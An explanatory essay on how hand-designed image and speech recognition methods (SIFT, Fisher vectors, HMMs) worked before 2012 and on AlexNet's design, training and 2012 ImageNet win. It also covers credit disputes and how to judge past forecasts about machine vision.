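# AlexNet and the forecasts about machine vision and speech that proved too pessimistic

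## How machines recognised images and speech before 2012

AlexNet is a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest for image recognition. It won by about ten percentage points. Within about two years, most researchers in computer vision, the field concerned with getting machines to identify what a picture shows, had dropped methods they had spent a decade refining. Before and after the contest, a number of experts went on record with forecasts about what machines would be able to recognise in images and speech, and which methods would work. Several of these forecasts were too pessimistic. Judging them fairly requires knowing what evidence the experts had at the time, including a long history of failed promises.

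Most of the older systems are now of historical interest. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, recalls spending twelve years on an earlier textbook, published in 2018, that was "somewhat obsolete before the ink dried" because deep learning had surpassed nearly all the old methods. Deep learning means training neural networks with several layers between input and output, so that the network learns both how to measure an image and how to make the final decision. In 2010, almost all vision researchers working with photographs still designed the measurements themselves.

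### From a photograph to a label

A computer stores a colour photograph of 500 by 500 pixels as 750,000 numbers, three brightness values for each pixel. If someone photographing a bicycle against a brick wall moves half a step to the left, most of those numbers change, although the bicycle is the same. Vision researchers dealt with this by describing small patches of the picture with measurements that such changes barely affected, condensing the measurements into one list of fixed length, and passing the list to a classifier.

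The best-known patch measurement was SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) describes in full. The program blurs the photograph by increasing amounts and subtracts each blurred copy from the next. It then searches the resulting stack of difference images for points that are brighter or darker than all 26 neighbours, eight in the same image and nine in each of the images above and below. The hub of a wheel might be such a point. The amount of blur at which the point stands out determines how large a patch the program measures, so a bicycle twice as far away yields a patch half as wide with much the same content. A photograph of this size gives about 2,000 points.

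Around each point, the program computes the gradient (the direction and strength of the change in brightness) on a grid of 16 by 16 samples. It rotates the grid to line up with the strongest direction in the patch, which corrects for camera tilt. Then it divides the grid into 4 by 4 cells and adds up the gradient strength in each of eight directions within each cell, giving 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. It scales this list to unit length to cancel any change in contrast. Finally, it caps every entry at 0.2 and rescales the list, so that a few very strong gradients, such as those from a glint on the handlebar, do not dominate.

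Lowe chose all of these settings by experiment. In tests on distorted copies of real images, 4 by 4 cells with eight directions matched patches best in hard cases, and a finer description could do worse because it was more sensitive to distortion. "Hand-engineered" therefore means that a person fixed the formula before the system received any labelled photographs, even if experiments guided the choice. Lowe's tests also involved finding the same object again in another view, whereas a system that labels photographs has to put two quite different bicycles in the same class.

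The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) is closely related to SIFT, but it covers the whole window with a regular grid of gradient histograms instead of searching for special points. *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* introduced the method, with pedestrians as the test case. Its success again depended on design choices: fine gradients, many directions, fairly coarse cells, and careful evening-out of contrast in overlapping blocks. On an older collection of pedestrian photographs from MIT, HOG separated people from background almost perfectly.

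The bicycle photograph is now an unordered set of 2,000 lists, each containing 128 numbers. Other photographs will have different numbers of lists, but a classifier needs input of fixed length. In *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*, Csurka, Dance and colleagues borrowed a solution from text classification, where programs sort documents by counting words and ignoring their order. They collected about 640,000 patches from 1,776 photographs in seven categories, including bikes, and computed a SIFT description of each patch. They then grouped similar descriptions using k-means, a standard clustering method, and the centres of these groups formed a "visual vocabulary". To encode a new photograph, the program assigns each patch to the nearest centre and counts the patches assigned to each one. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the bicycle photograph becomes a list of 1,000 counts. They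 found that increasing the vocabulary from 1,000 words to 2,500 improved accuracy only slightly.

A visual word need not correspond to a nameable thing, such as a wheel or an eye. The counts also contain almost no information about where the visual words appear in the photograph, so cutting it into patches and shuffling them would leave the counts nearly unchanged. This is why the method is called "bag of visual words".

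Assigning each patch to one centre also throws away how far from the centre it fell. The Fisher vector, as Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, present it, keeps that information. In place of 1,000 centres it uses a Gaussian mixture, which describes the patches of all images as K overlapping clouds, each with a weight w, a centre μ and a spread σ. The program then records how the patches of one particular photograph deviate from each cloud. For the centre of cloud k the formula is

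G(k) = 1 / (T √w_k) × Σ_t γ_t(k) × (x_t − μ_k) / σ_k

Here x_t is the t-th of the T patch descriptions in the photograph, and γ_t(k), between 0 and 1, is how strongly it belongs to cloud k. G(k) measures how far, and in which direction, the bicycle's patches sit on average from the cloud's centre. Similar terms cover the cloud's spread and weight. With D numbers per patch, the whole vector has (2D + 1) × K entries, so 128-number patches and 256 clouds give 65,792. Sánchez and colleagues computed one vector for the whole image and one each for its top, middle and bottom stripes, then joined the four, which restored some rough information about layout.

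The last stage was a support vector machine, or SVM. It treats each photograph's list x as a point in space and finds the flat boundary that separates two classes with the widest possible gap between the boundary and the nearest training examples. The sign of w·x + b, where w and b are set in training, determines the label of a new photograph. For seven categories, Csurka and colleagues trained seven SVMs, each separating one category from all the others, and chose the category with the highest output. Their overall error was 15 percent, against 28 percent with a simpler statistical classifier. The system recognised 91 percent of the bikes but only 55 percent of the phones. In some correctly labelled photographs, most of the patches lay on the background. Csurka and colleagues took this as evidence that the method copes with clutter, but a classifier that had learned which surroundings go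 with which objects would produce the same result.

SVMs can also draw curved boundaries, and the winners of the main vision contest in 2007 and 2008 used these with many kinds of patch measurement at once. But Sánchez and colleagues point out that the computing needed to train such machines grows with somewhere between the square and the cube of the number of images, so ten times the images takes 100 to 1,000 times the computing. This was practical because image collections were small. The Fisher vector was attractive because it did well with flat boundaries, for which the computing grows only in proportion to the number of images.

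In the finished system, people had designed the patch detector, the 128-number formula, the pooling rule, the vocabulary size and the stripes. The computer had learned the positions of the visual words or clouds, mostly from unlabelled patches, and had learned the SVM's boundary from labelled photographs. The labels had little or no influence on anything before the boundary. If the formula discarded a property that separates a mountain bike from a racing bike (the version used by Csurka and colleagues discarded all colour), no number of labelled photographs could restore it.

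Systems built on hand-designed measurements were nevertheless the state of the art. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the winner of the first ImageNet contest, in 2010, used SIFT and another hand-designed measurement with an SVM and had an error rate of 28.2 percent. The 2011 winner used Fisher vectors and had an error rate of 25.8 percent. An observer in early 2012 would therefore have seen a gain of 2.4 points in a year, though this is only a rough guide to the pace of progress because the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories between the two contests.

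### From a sound to a sentence

Speech recognisers of the same period worked in a similar way, though they relied more on statistics. Suppose someone takes one second to say "call the bank" into a telephone. The recogniser cuts the sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, for a total of about 100. For each slice, it measures the energy in a few dozen frequency bands, spaced roughly as the human ear spaces them, and condenses these measurements to about 13 numbers. It then adds how fast each number is changing and how fast that change is itself changing, which brings the total to 39 numbers per slice. Engineers designed this procedure, just as Lowe designed SIFT.

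A hidden Markov model, or HMM, connects the slices to words. It treats speech as a sequence of states that can't be observed directly. Each speech sound typically has three states, for its beginning, middle and end. At every slice, the model has some probability of staying in the current state and some probability of moving on, which allows for both fast and slow speech. Each state has its own Gaussian mixture, the same mathematical object used in the Fisher vector. The mixture gives the probability of observing a particular set of 39 numbers in that state. A pronunciation dictionary, written largely by human experts, represents each word as a sequence of sounds.

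The acoustic evidence alone cannot separate "banks" from "bank's", or "two" from "too", because they sound the same. An n-gram language model helps by giving the probability of each word from the n − 1 words before it, based on counts in a large body of text. The recogniser then searches for the word sequence W that maximises

P(X | W) × P(W)

where X stands for the slices, the HMM and its mixtures supply P(X | W), and the n-gram model supplies P(W). Computers learned the mixtures, the transition probabilities and the word counts from data. People supplied the 39 numbers, the dictionary and the assumption that speech is a chain of such states. Nearly every serious recogniser had this structure from the 1980s until about 2010.

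### Networks that learn their own measurements

A convolutional network takes an image's pixels as input. Its first layer has a set of small filters, each a grid of weights, for example 5 by 5. The network places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds the 25 products and records the sum, then slides the filter along and repeats. The sums form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. Because the network uses the same 25 weights at every position, it can detect a pattern anywhere in the image after learning it in one place. Later layers apply their own filters to these maps to detect combinations of patterns, and some layers shrink the maps. The last layers turn the result into one score for each category.

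Filters were not new. The gradient in SIFT comes from a small filter that subtracts a pixel's left neighbour from its right one. A convolutional network, however, learns its filters' weights from labelled images. The weights start out random. The computer compares the network's output with the correct label, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error (a procedure called backpropagation), and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many times over the training images, so the labels influence the weights in every layer, including the first.

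Wang and Raj (2017), in *On the Origin of Deep Learning*, trace convolutional neural networks to Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron and credit Yann LeCun's LeNet with showing that deep networks could work in practice. LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories built a series of these networks to read handwriting. A 1988 system used 18 filters designed by hand. The 1989 version learned its filters from 7,291 images of digits from US mail, each 16 by 16 pixels, and took three days to train on a workstation of the time. From 1996, NCR sold banks cheque-reading machines that used a later LeNet. By one estimate, these machines were reading 20 million cheques a day in 2001, about a tenth of all cheques in the United States.

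People who followed the field therefore knew that convolutional networks could work. But the cheque-reading LeNet had only about 60,000 weights and processed small greyscale images of single characters, which other, partly hand-built components had located and cut out. In 2010 it was unclear whether the same idea would work on cluttered colour photographs of a thousand kinds of object, and few people were trying to find out because neural networks were held in low regard.

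### Test sets and scores

Progress in both fields is visible mainly in results on shared test sets. Everyone trains on the same examples, and the organisers keep back others for scoring. The image collections differed enormously in size.

| Collection | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 101 | about 9,000, of which usually 15 to 30 per category for training |
| PASCAL VOC 2010 | 20 | 19,737 |
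| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 20 | 21,738 |
| ImageNet contest, 2010 | 1,000 | 1,461,406 |
| ImageNet, whole collection | 21,841 | 14,197,122 |

PASCAL VOC, a yearly competition that began in 2005, was the benchmark vision researchers trusted most before 2012. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges English words by meaning, and its organisers paid people online to check the images. ILSVRC, a yearly contest using 1,000 of ImageNet's categories, ran from 2010 to 2017.

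**Top-5 error**, the contest's score, is the percentage of images for which the correct label is not among the system's five guesses. If the bicycle photograph is labelled "mountain bike", the image counts as correct even if the system guesses "tricycle" first and "mountain bike" third. Guessing at random among 1,000 categories would give a top-5 error of 99.5 percent. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that the contest allows five guesses because each image has only one official label but may show several objects, so a picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple. They add that counting only the first guess produced the same ranking of teams in the early contests.

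**Mean average precision**, or mAP, measures performance on detection, where the system must also draw a box around each object. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, exceeds one half. If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels, a box of the same size that is 20 pixels too far to the right passes (8,000 / 12,000 = 0.67), and one that is 40 pixels off fails (6,000 / 14,000 = 0.43). The system also gives each box a confidence score. Suppose the test images contain four bicycles and the detector returns four boxes, which from most to least confident are right, right, wrong and right. The share of boxes so far that were right is calculated at each correct box, giving 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The fourth bicycle, which the detector missed, scores zero. In its simplest form, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 69 percent. If the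 same detector scores 41 percent on dogs, its mAP over the two categories is 55 percent. Contests have used slightly different ways of averaging, so scores from different years of a benchmark may not be directly comparable.

**Word error rate** (WER) is the score used for speech recognition. To calculate it, one aligns the recogniser's output with what the speaker said, counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and divides the total by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says the ten words "please call the bank on Monday and ask about cheques" and the recogniser outputs "please call a bank Monday and ask about the cheques", it has substituted "a" for "the", deleted "on" and inserted "the" before "cheques". These three errors give a WER of 30 percent. Because insertions count, a very bad recogniser's WER can exceed 100 percent.

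### The summer of 1966 and what came after

The most famous forecast in computer vision was too optimistic. On 7 July 1966 Seymour Papert, who worked with Marvin Minsky in the artificial intelligence group at MIT, circulated a plan for the group's summer workers. *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) aimed at "a significant part of a visual system", though people often retell it as the story of a professor who expected students to solve vision over the holidays. In July the programs were to analyse scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, each face in a uniform colour or texture, against a plain background. In August they were to handle objects with complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then "tools, cups, etc." The final goal was for the system to name objects by matching them against a vocabulary of known ones. Papert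 split the work into about ten parts, from colour measurements to the tracing of outlines, and assigned most of them to people by name.

The group did not get as far as naming cups that summer. Three years later, Minsky and Papert's *1968–1969 Progress Report* (1969) still described their vision research at length. The winner of the first ImageNet contest, held 44 years after that summer, missed more than a quarter of the photographs even with five guesses for each. Part of the trouble, most likely, was that people see without effort, so nobody could tell by introspection how much work seeing involves.

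Vision was one of several disappointments in artificial intelligence. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and American funding for it collapsed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill was similarly harsh about artificial intelligence as a whole in a report to the British research council, and British funding collapsed too. Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1982 in the hope of building computers that could hold conversations and interpret pictures, and ended a decade later without them.

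Anyone who had entered the field by the 1990s had seen others lose their funding because of bold promises, while calling a problem hard carried little risk. But cautious forecasts had also been right for forty years. Experts who extrapolated from that record were using the best evidence available, so the incentive to be cautious doesn't make their forecasts insincere.

### When a forecast counts as too pessimistic

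A forecast was too pessimistic if researchers later achieved what the forecaster had called impossible, distant or dependent on another approach, and did so sooner than the forecaster had allowed or by the means the forecaster had doubted. This is a stricter and fairer test than setting a gloomy sentence beside a later success, which is easy with hindsight. Whether we can show that a forecast was too pessimistic depends on its wording.

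A forecast is easier to check if it gives a date, because "not for a long time" is compatible with almost any outcome. It also helps if the forecast names a specific task, ideally with a score. "No program will exceed 60 percent mAP on PASCAL VOC" is easier to test than "computers will not understand images". Many forecasts also carry a condition, most often "with current methods". Someone who said in 2010 that SIFT and SVMs would never get below 10 percent top-5 error was not proved wrong when a convolutional network did. If they also said that the solution required detailed three-dimensional models of objects, that claim could be wrong, and it is the one to check. A forecast cannot be scored if the forecaster would not have accepted any result as a refutation.

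Papert's plan was a clear forecast by these standards, and it clearly failed. It specified the months, listed the objects and made no conditions. If the program could not name a cup at the end of August, that would have counted against the forecast.

A 2004 prediction by Csurka and colleagues is much harder to score. They wrote that, as the number of categories grew, unordered patches would "not suffice" and their method would need geometric information, but they gave no date and no figure for what would suffice. By 2011 a Fisher-vector system had won a contest with 1,000 categories, and the geometry that Sánchez and colleagues added to such vectors amounted to three horizontal stripes. The wording is too loose to count the prediction as right or wrong. It could be called wrong because such systems did so well with so little geometry, or right because an error of 25.8 percent is too high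 to be called sufficient.

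## AlexNet: the network, its training and the 2012 result

AlexNet belongs to the same family as the LeNet that read cheques in the 1990s, but has about a thousand times as many weights. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) describe five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with about 60 million parameters. Parameters are the numbers set during training, which are the weights plus one constant for each filter or neuron. The team trained the network on 1.2 million labelled photographs in five to six days, using two graphics cards. They entered it in the contest as "SuperVision", and the name AlexNet caught on later.

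### The eight layers

Krizhevsky and colleagues did little to prepare the images. They shrank each photograph until its shorter side measured 256 pixels, cut out the central square, and subtracted from each pixel its average value over the training set. The network takes a patch of 224 by 224 pixels from that square, or 150,528 numbers across the three colours. It doesn't use SIFT descriptions or a visual vocabulary.

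The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. Each filter has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, plus a constant (the bias) that the network adds to the sum, so the layer has 96 × 364 = 34,944 parameters. Each filter moves across the image in steps of four pixels and stops at 55 positions in each direction, or 3,025 in total. (An image 224 pixels wide does not give exactly 55 positions. The layer's published output count of 290,400 equals 55 × 55 × 96, which fits an image 227 pixels wide, or one of 224 with a narrow border added.) The network uses each weight once at every position, so a layer with fewer than 35,000 parameters performs 363 × 96 × 3,025 = 105,415,200 multiplications per image.

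In a fully connected layer, every neuron has its own weight for every input and uses it once. Pooling after the fifth convolutional layer leaves 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers. The first fully connected layer has 4,096 neurons, so it needs 9,216 × 4,096 = 37,748,736 weights and 4,096 biases. Together, these make up 62 percent of the network's parameters. The same arithmetic for the other layers gives the following counts.

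| Layer | Filters or neurons | Parameters | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 | 34,944 | 105 million |
| Convolutional 2 | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 307,456 | 224 million |
| Convolutional 3 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 885,120 | 150 million |
| Convolutional 4 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 663,936 | 112 million |
| Convolutional 5 | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 442,624 | 75 million |
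| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 neurons | 37,752,832 | 38 million |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 neurons | 16,781,312 | 17 million |
| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 neurons | 4,097,000 | 4 million |
| Whole network | | 60,965,224 | about 724 million |

The convolutional layers hold less than 4 percent of the parameters but do 92 percent of the multiplications. They also matter more to the network's accuracy than their share of the parameters suggests. When Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the middle layers, the top-1 error (the share of images for which the network's top prediction is wrong) rose by about two percentage points.

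A formula called softmax turns the last layer's 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by their sum. Training adjusts the parameters to maximize the probability of the correct label. The five most probable labels are the network's five guesses.

During training, the 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer came to respond to edges at various angles and spacings and to blobs of colour. Nobody had specified these features, but they were close to the brightness gradients that Lowe had built into SIFT. The later layers' computations are harder to describe, but Krizhevsky and colleagues checked them indirectly. They took the 4,096 numbers that the last hidden layer produces for a test photograph and looked for the training photographs with the most similar numbers. For a dog or an elephant, the search returned other dogs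 or elephants in various poses, although the pictures had little in common pixel by pixel.

### How the team trained it

Training proceeds in small steps. After each group of 128 photographs, the program applies backpropagation and updates every weight w by this rule:

v ← 0.9 v − 0.0005 ε w − ε g

w ← w + v

Here g is the gradient, the change in error per unit change in w, averaged over the 128 photographs. The learning rate ε sets the size of the step. The term 0.9 v, called momentum, carries over most of the previous step, so that movements in a consistent direction build up. The middle term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Krizhevsky and colleagues started with ε at 0.01 and manually divided it by ten whenever the error on a separate set of validation images stopped falling, which they did three times.

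The contest's training set had 1,281,167 photographs, according to the organisers' slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012). AlexNet went through the set about 90 times in groups of 128, which makes about 900,000 updates to its weights. If the backward calculation takes about twice as many multiplications as the forward one, which is the usual rule of thumb, training took roughly 250 quadrillion multiplications. It ran on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards sold for video games at about 500 dollars each.

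Several design choices made this feasible or improved the result, and Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the effect of most of them. They ranked the **rectified linear unit**, or ReLU, first. Every neuron passes its sum x through a simple curved or bent function, because without one a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The standard choice was tanh(x), which flattens out towards 1 or −1 when x is far from zero. At x = 3 its slope is only about 0.01. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so two such neurons in a row reduce the learning signal to about a ten-thousandth. ReLU computes max(0, x) instead, and its slope is 1 for every positive x, however large. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a training error of 25 percent six times faster than the same network with tanh. This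 comparison measured training speed on a much smaller problem and did not directly test accuracy on ImageNet. But if a six-day training run took a month instead, there would be far less time for experiments.

One GTX 580 had three gigabytes of memory, too little for the network the team wanted, so they split it over two cards, with half of the filters on each. The third convolutional layer and the fully connected layers took input from both cards. The second, fourth and fifth convolutional layers took input only from the maps on their own card, which reduced traffic between the cards. This is why the second layer's filters are 48 maps deep although the first layer produces 96 maps. Compared with a one-card network that had half as many filters in most convolutional layers, the two-card version lowered top-1 error by 1.7 percentage points and top-5 error by 1.2. The gain came from the larger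 network, which the split made possible. As a side effect of the split, the first-layer filters on one card became almost entirely insensitive to colour in every training run, while those on the other specialised in it.

AlexNet shrinks its maps with **overlapping pooling**, a form of max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. Earlier networks used windows placed side by side, such as 2 by 2 windows two pixels apart. AlexNet's windows are 3 by 3 and also two pixels apart, so neighbouring windows share a row or column. The overlap lowered top-1 error by 0.4 points and top-5 error by 0.3. AlexNet also uses local response normalisation, which divides each neuron's output by a quantity that grows with the outputs of neighbouring filters at the same position, so strong responses suppress one another. This lowered top-1 error by 1.4 points and top-5 error by 1.2.

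The remaining techniques deal with overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Even ImageNet was small for a network of this size. A label that picks one category out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, so the labels in the training set supply about 13 million bits to determine 61 million parameters.

**Data augmentation** enlarges the training set by altering the photographs in ways that leave the label correct. A 224-pixel patch can sit in 32 × 32 positions inside a 256-pixel square, and the program may also mirror it, which gives 2,048 versions of each photograph. These overlap heavily, so they help much less than 2,048 new photographs would. Krizhevsky and colleagues give no error rate for training without the random patches, but they report that overfitting would have forced them to use a much smaller network. At test time the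 network classifies ten patches, taken from the four corners and the centre and their mirror images, and averages the probabilities. On the 2010 test set this reduced top-5 error from 18.3 to 17.0 percent. A second kind of augmentation shifted the colours of each training image slightly, as a change of lighting would, and lowered top-1 error by more than one point. An ordinary processor prepared the altered images while the graphics cards trained on the previous batch, so augmentation added no training time.

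**Dropout** acts on the first two fully connected layers, which contain most of the parameters. Each time the program presents a training image, it sets the output of each neuron in those layers to zero with a probability of one half. Because a neuron can't rely on any particular other neuron being active, it has to learn features that are useful in combination with many different sets of neurons. At test time all the neurons are used, with their outputs halved, and the result approximates the average of a very large number of networks that share their weights. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that the network overfitted substantially without it, but they again give no error rate, so their experiments don't show how much dropout contributed to the 2012 result.

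### The contest table

The organisers scored the entries on 100,000 photographs whose labels they had kept secret. The winning entry missed 15,315 of them, a top-5 error of **15.3 percent**. ISI, a team from the University of Tokyo, came second with **26.2 percent**. The table lists the best result that ImageNet published for each of the six teams in the classification task.

| Team | Top-5 error (percent) | Method |
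|---|---|---|
| SuperVision, with extra training images | 15.3 | Seven convolutional networks, averaged |
| SuperVision, contest images only | 16.4 | Five convolutional networks, averaged |
| ISI | 26.2 | Fisher vectors on four kinds of hand-designed measurement |
| Oxford VGG | 27.0 | Fisher vectors and SVMs |
| XRCE/INRIA | 27.1 | Fisher vectors and SVMs |
| University of Amsterdam | 29.6 | Coded colour measurements and SVMs |
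| LEAR-XRCE | 34.5 | Fisher vectors, compared with class averages |

AlexNet's lead of almost eleven points was unusually large. Less than one point separated the second, third and fourth teams, and the best hand-designed system did no better than the 2011 winner's error rate of 25.8 percent, although the categories had changed somewhat between the two years.

Some accounts, including Dotan and Milli's *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2020), put AlexNet's error at 16.4 percent rather than 15.3. Both figures are official, but they belong to different entries. A single network as described above had an error of 18.2 percent. The team trained five of them from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions, which reduced the error to 16.4 percent. They also trained a variant with a sixth convolutional layer on the entire ImageNet collection of autumn 2011,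 some 15 million images in 22,000 categories, and then continued its training on the contest images. One such network had an error of 16.6 percent, and averaging two of them with the original five gave 15.3. When Deng and colleagues presented the results, they plotted the best error rates of the three contests so far as 0.28, 0.26 and 0.16, so they evidently used the entry trained only on the contest's own images.

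The 18.2 percent figure is the most informative of these numbers for judging the method, because it comes from a single network trained without the extra images. It is still eight points better than ISI's result, even though ISI combined classifiers for four kinds of measurement. Krizhevsky and colleagues could also run experiments on the 2010 contest's test set, because the organisers had released its labels. A single network had a top-5 error of 17.0 percent there, compared with 28.2 for the 2010 winner and 25.7 for the best result published since, which used Fisher vectors. On a larger version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories, the top-5 error was 40.9 percent, against a previous best of 60.9. The lead therefore did not depend on one favourable test set, though all of these sets came from ImageNet.

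The Toronto entry's lead was also spread over nearly all the categories. In a later comparison on ImageNet's website, it beat ISI's entry by 52 points on weasels and 39 on Great Danes, while ISI's largest advantage was six points, on fountains, jigsaw puzzles and chain-link fences. Both entries had trouble with ladles, of which Toronto's recognised 31 percent and ISI's 11 percent.

SuperVision also won the contest's second task, in which a system had to name the object and draw a box around it. Its error was 33.5 percent, against 50.0 for Oxford, but its advantage was less uniform than in the first task. In ImageNet's analysis, Oxford did better on the 239 categories whose objects were hardest to locate, many of them small, and led by 65 points on volleyballs. Oxford's detector compared hand-designed descriptions of many windows in the image with a template for each category. AlexNet had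 proved able to identify what was in a picture, but it was less clear whether it could find a small object in a cluttered one. The team did not enter the third task, distinguishing 120 breeds of dog, which ISI won. When researchers discussed the results at a workshop in Florence that October, much of the debate was about how far the success would extend.

### Earlier networks on graphics cards

Few of AlexNet's techniques were new. Convolutional layers and training by backpropagation date from the 1980s, and max-pooling from the early 1990s. Kunihiko Fukushima had used rectified linear units in 1969, as had Vinod Nair and Hinton in 2010. Random shifts and distortions of the training images were standard in digit recognition. Hinton's group had introduced dropout a few months before the contest. The team's own contributions were its scheme for dividing a network between two GPUs and the scale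 of the project.

Researchers had also trained neural networks on graphics cards before AlexNet. A graphics card draws pictures by doing the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once, and neural networks consist mostly of such arithmetic. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) explains that until 2007, programmers could use the cards only by rewriting their calculations as graphical operations. Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung did this in 2004 and sped up an ordinary neural network about twentyfold. Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues did it in 2006 and sped up a small convolutional network fourfold.

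The closest forerunner came from IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, January 2011) described a flexible program for training convolutional networks on the GTX 480 and the GTX 580, which AlexNet also used. For large networks, it ran more than 60 times faster than a well-optimised program on an ordinary processor, so one pass through a training set took 35 minutes instead of more than 35 hours. The networks had max-pooling and tanh units. Cireşan and colleagues trained them by plain backpropagation from random weights, without unsupervised pre-training, a preparatory stage that many specialists then thought deep networks needed. On CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky had assembled as a student in 2009, they reduced the best published error from 20.4 to 19.5 percent.

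A year later Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, averaged several such networks and reached an error of 11.2 percent on the same collection. On German traffic signs their error was 0.54 percent, about half that of human test subjects. They also trained on 938,679 handwritten Chinese characters in 3,755 classes and reached an error of 6.5 percent, compared with 10.0 percent for the best earlier method. That training set had nearly three quarters as many images as AlexNet's and almost four times as many classes. But each image was a single character centred in a greyscale square of 48 by 48 pixels, so the network received 2,304 numbers per image, while AlexNet received 150,528. The traffic sign images came with a box marking the sign. None of these tasks required a network to find which part of a large, cluttered photograph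 mattered.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a director of IDSIA and co-author of these papers, has argued ever since that they deserve the credit usually given to AlexNet. In March 2012, half a year before the ImageNet contest, Schmidhuber (2012) was already publicising the group's contest victories and stressing that "No unsupervised pre-training is required". In December 2013 his timeline of the field, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), described the ImageNet winner as a variant of the Lugano network. *2011: DanNet Triggers Deep CNN Revolution* (Schmidhuber, 2021) makes the case most fully and names the network after Dan Cireşan. The network won four contests in a row between May 2011 and September 2012, on Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, the segmentation of microscope images, and signs of cancer in tissue. Schmidhuber calls AlexNet "similar" and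 adds that rectified linear units and dropout helped but were not really necessary for winning vision contests. He thinks the important step at the time was making known methods fast on graphics cards.

Much of this is right. The dates are not in doubt, and Krizhevsky and colleagues cite both Lugano papers, calling their own two-card design "somewhat similar" to the columns in the earlier paper. Convolutional networks had already taken first and second place in the traffic-sign contest of August 2011. According to Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), the Lugano entry had a third of the error of its closest neural-network competitor, from Yann LeCun's group, and a sixth of the error of the best method without neural networks. AlexNet was therefore neither the first deep convolutional network to run on a graphics card nor the first to win a vision contest.

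The word "triggers" is harder to defend. Cireşan and colleagues presented their results at the main computer vision conference in the summer of 2012. That September, five of the six teams in the ImageNet classification task still submitted hand-designed systems, and within two years of the contest nearly all entries were deep networks. Dotan and Milli ask why success in only some competitions changed the discipline. Part of their answer is that ImageNet was much larger than earlier collections, and that people took a good result on it as a sign that the method would work elsewhere. Many vision researchers regarded collections such as CIFAR-10 as toys. Jitendra Malik of Berkeley, then a sceptic, had told Hinton that only results on the realistic photographs vision researchers used would convince them. ImageNet had such photographs, and the best hand-designed systems had been competing on it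 for two years. The Lugano group could have entered but did not. That they used the method first is compatible with AlexNet's role in persuading the field, and most of the dispute comes from treating the two as a single question.

### Data, computing power and design

Which of these causes looks decisive depends on what one compares AlexNet with.

AlexNet differed from the other 2012 entries because it could use the labels to change how it measured each photograph, all the way down to the first layer of filters, and had enough computing power to do so. Data cannot explain its win, because every team had the same 1.28 million labelled photographs. SuperVision used additional images only for its best entry, and it would have won by almost ten points without them. Other teams also took advantage of size. XRCE/INRIA submitted one system that described each photograph with about 64,000 numbers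 and another that used about a million. The larger description lowered the error from 33.4 to 27.1 percent, but the extra numbers came from the same fixed formulas.

Like AlexNet, the Lugano networks of 2011 learned their measurements and ran on graphics cards. But when Cireşan and colleagues enlarged their CIFAR-10 network from 100 maps per layer to 300, the error fell only from 20.3 to 19.5 percent, and at 400 maps it stopped falling. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. A bigger network had little more to learn from them, so nobody could have used CIFAR-10 to find out how much a network of AlexNet's size would achieve. Looking back in 2017, Krizhevsky and colleagues gave much of the credit to the researchers who had spent years developing convolutional networks, but they called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient".

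AlexNet's result depended on the computing power of graphics cards. Cireşan and colleagues had measured a 60-fold speed advantage for one card. By that measure, AlexNet's six-day training run would take about a year on an ordinary processor, and longer if one allows for its second card. A researcher might have accepted one run of that length, but finding a good design takes dozens, because each comparison of pooling, normalisation or depth requires training another network. Other groups could also have had this computing power, since it required only about a thousand dollars' worth of cards and a programmer who could make them run fast.

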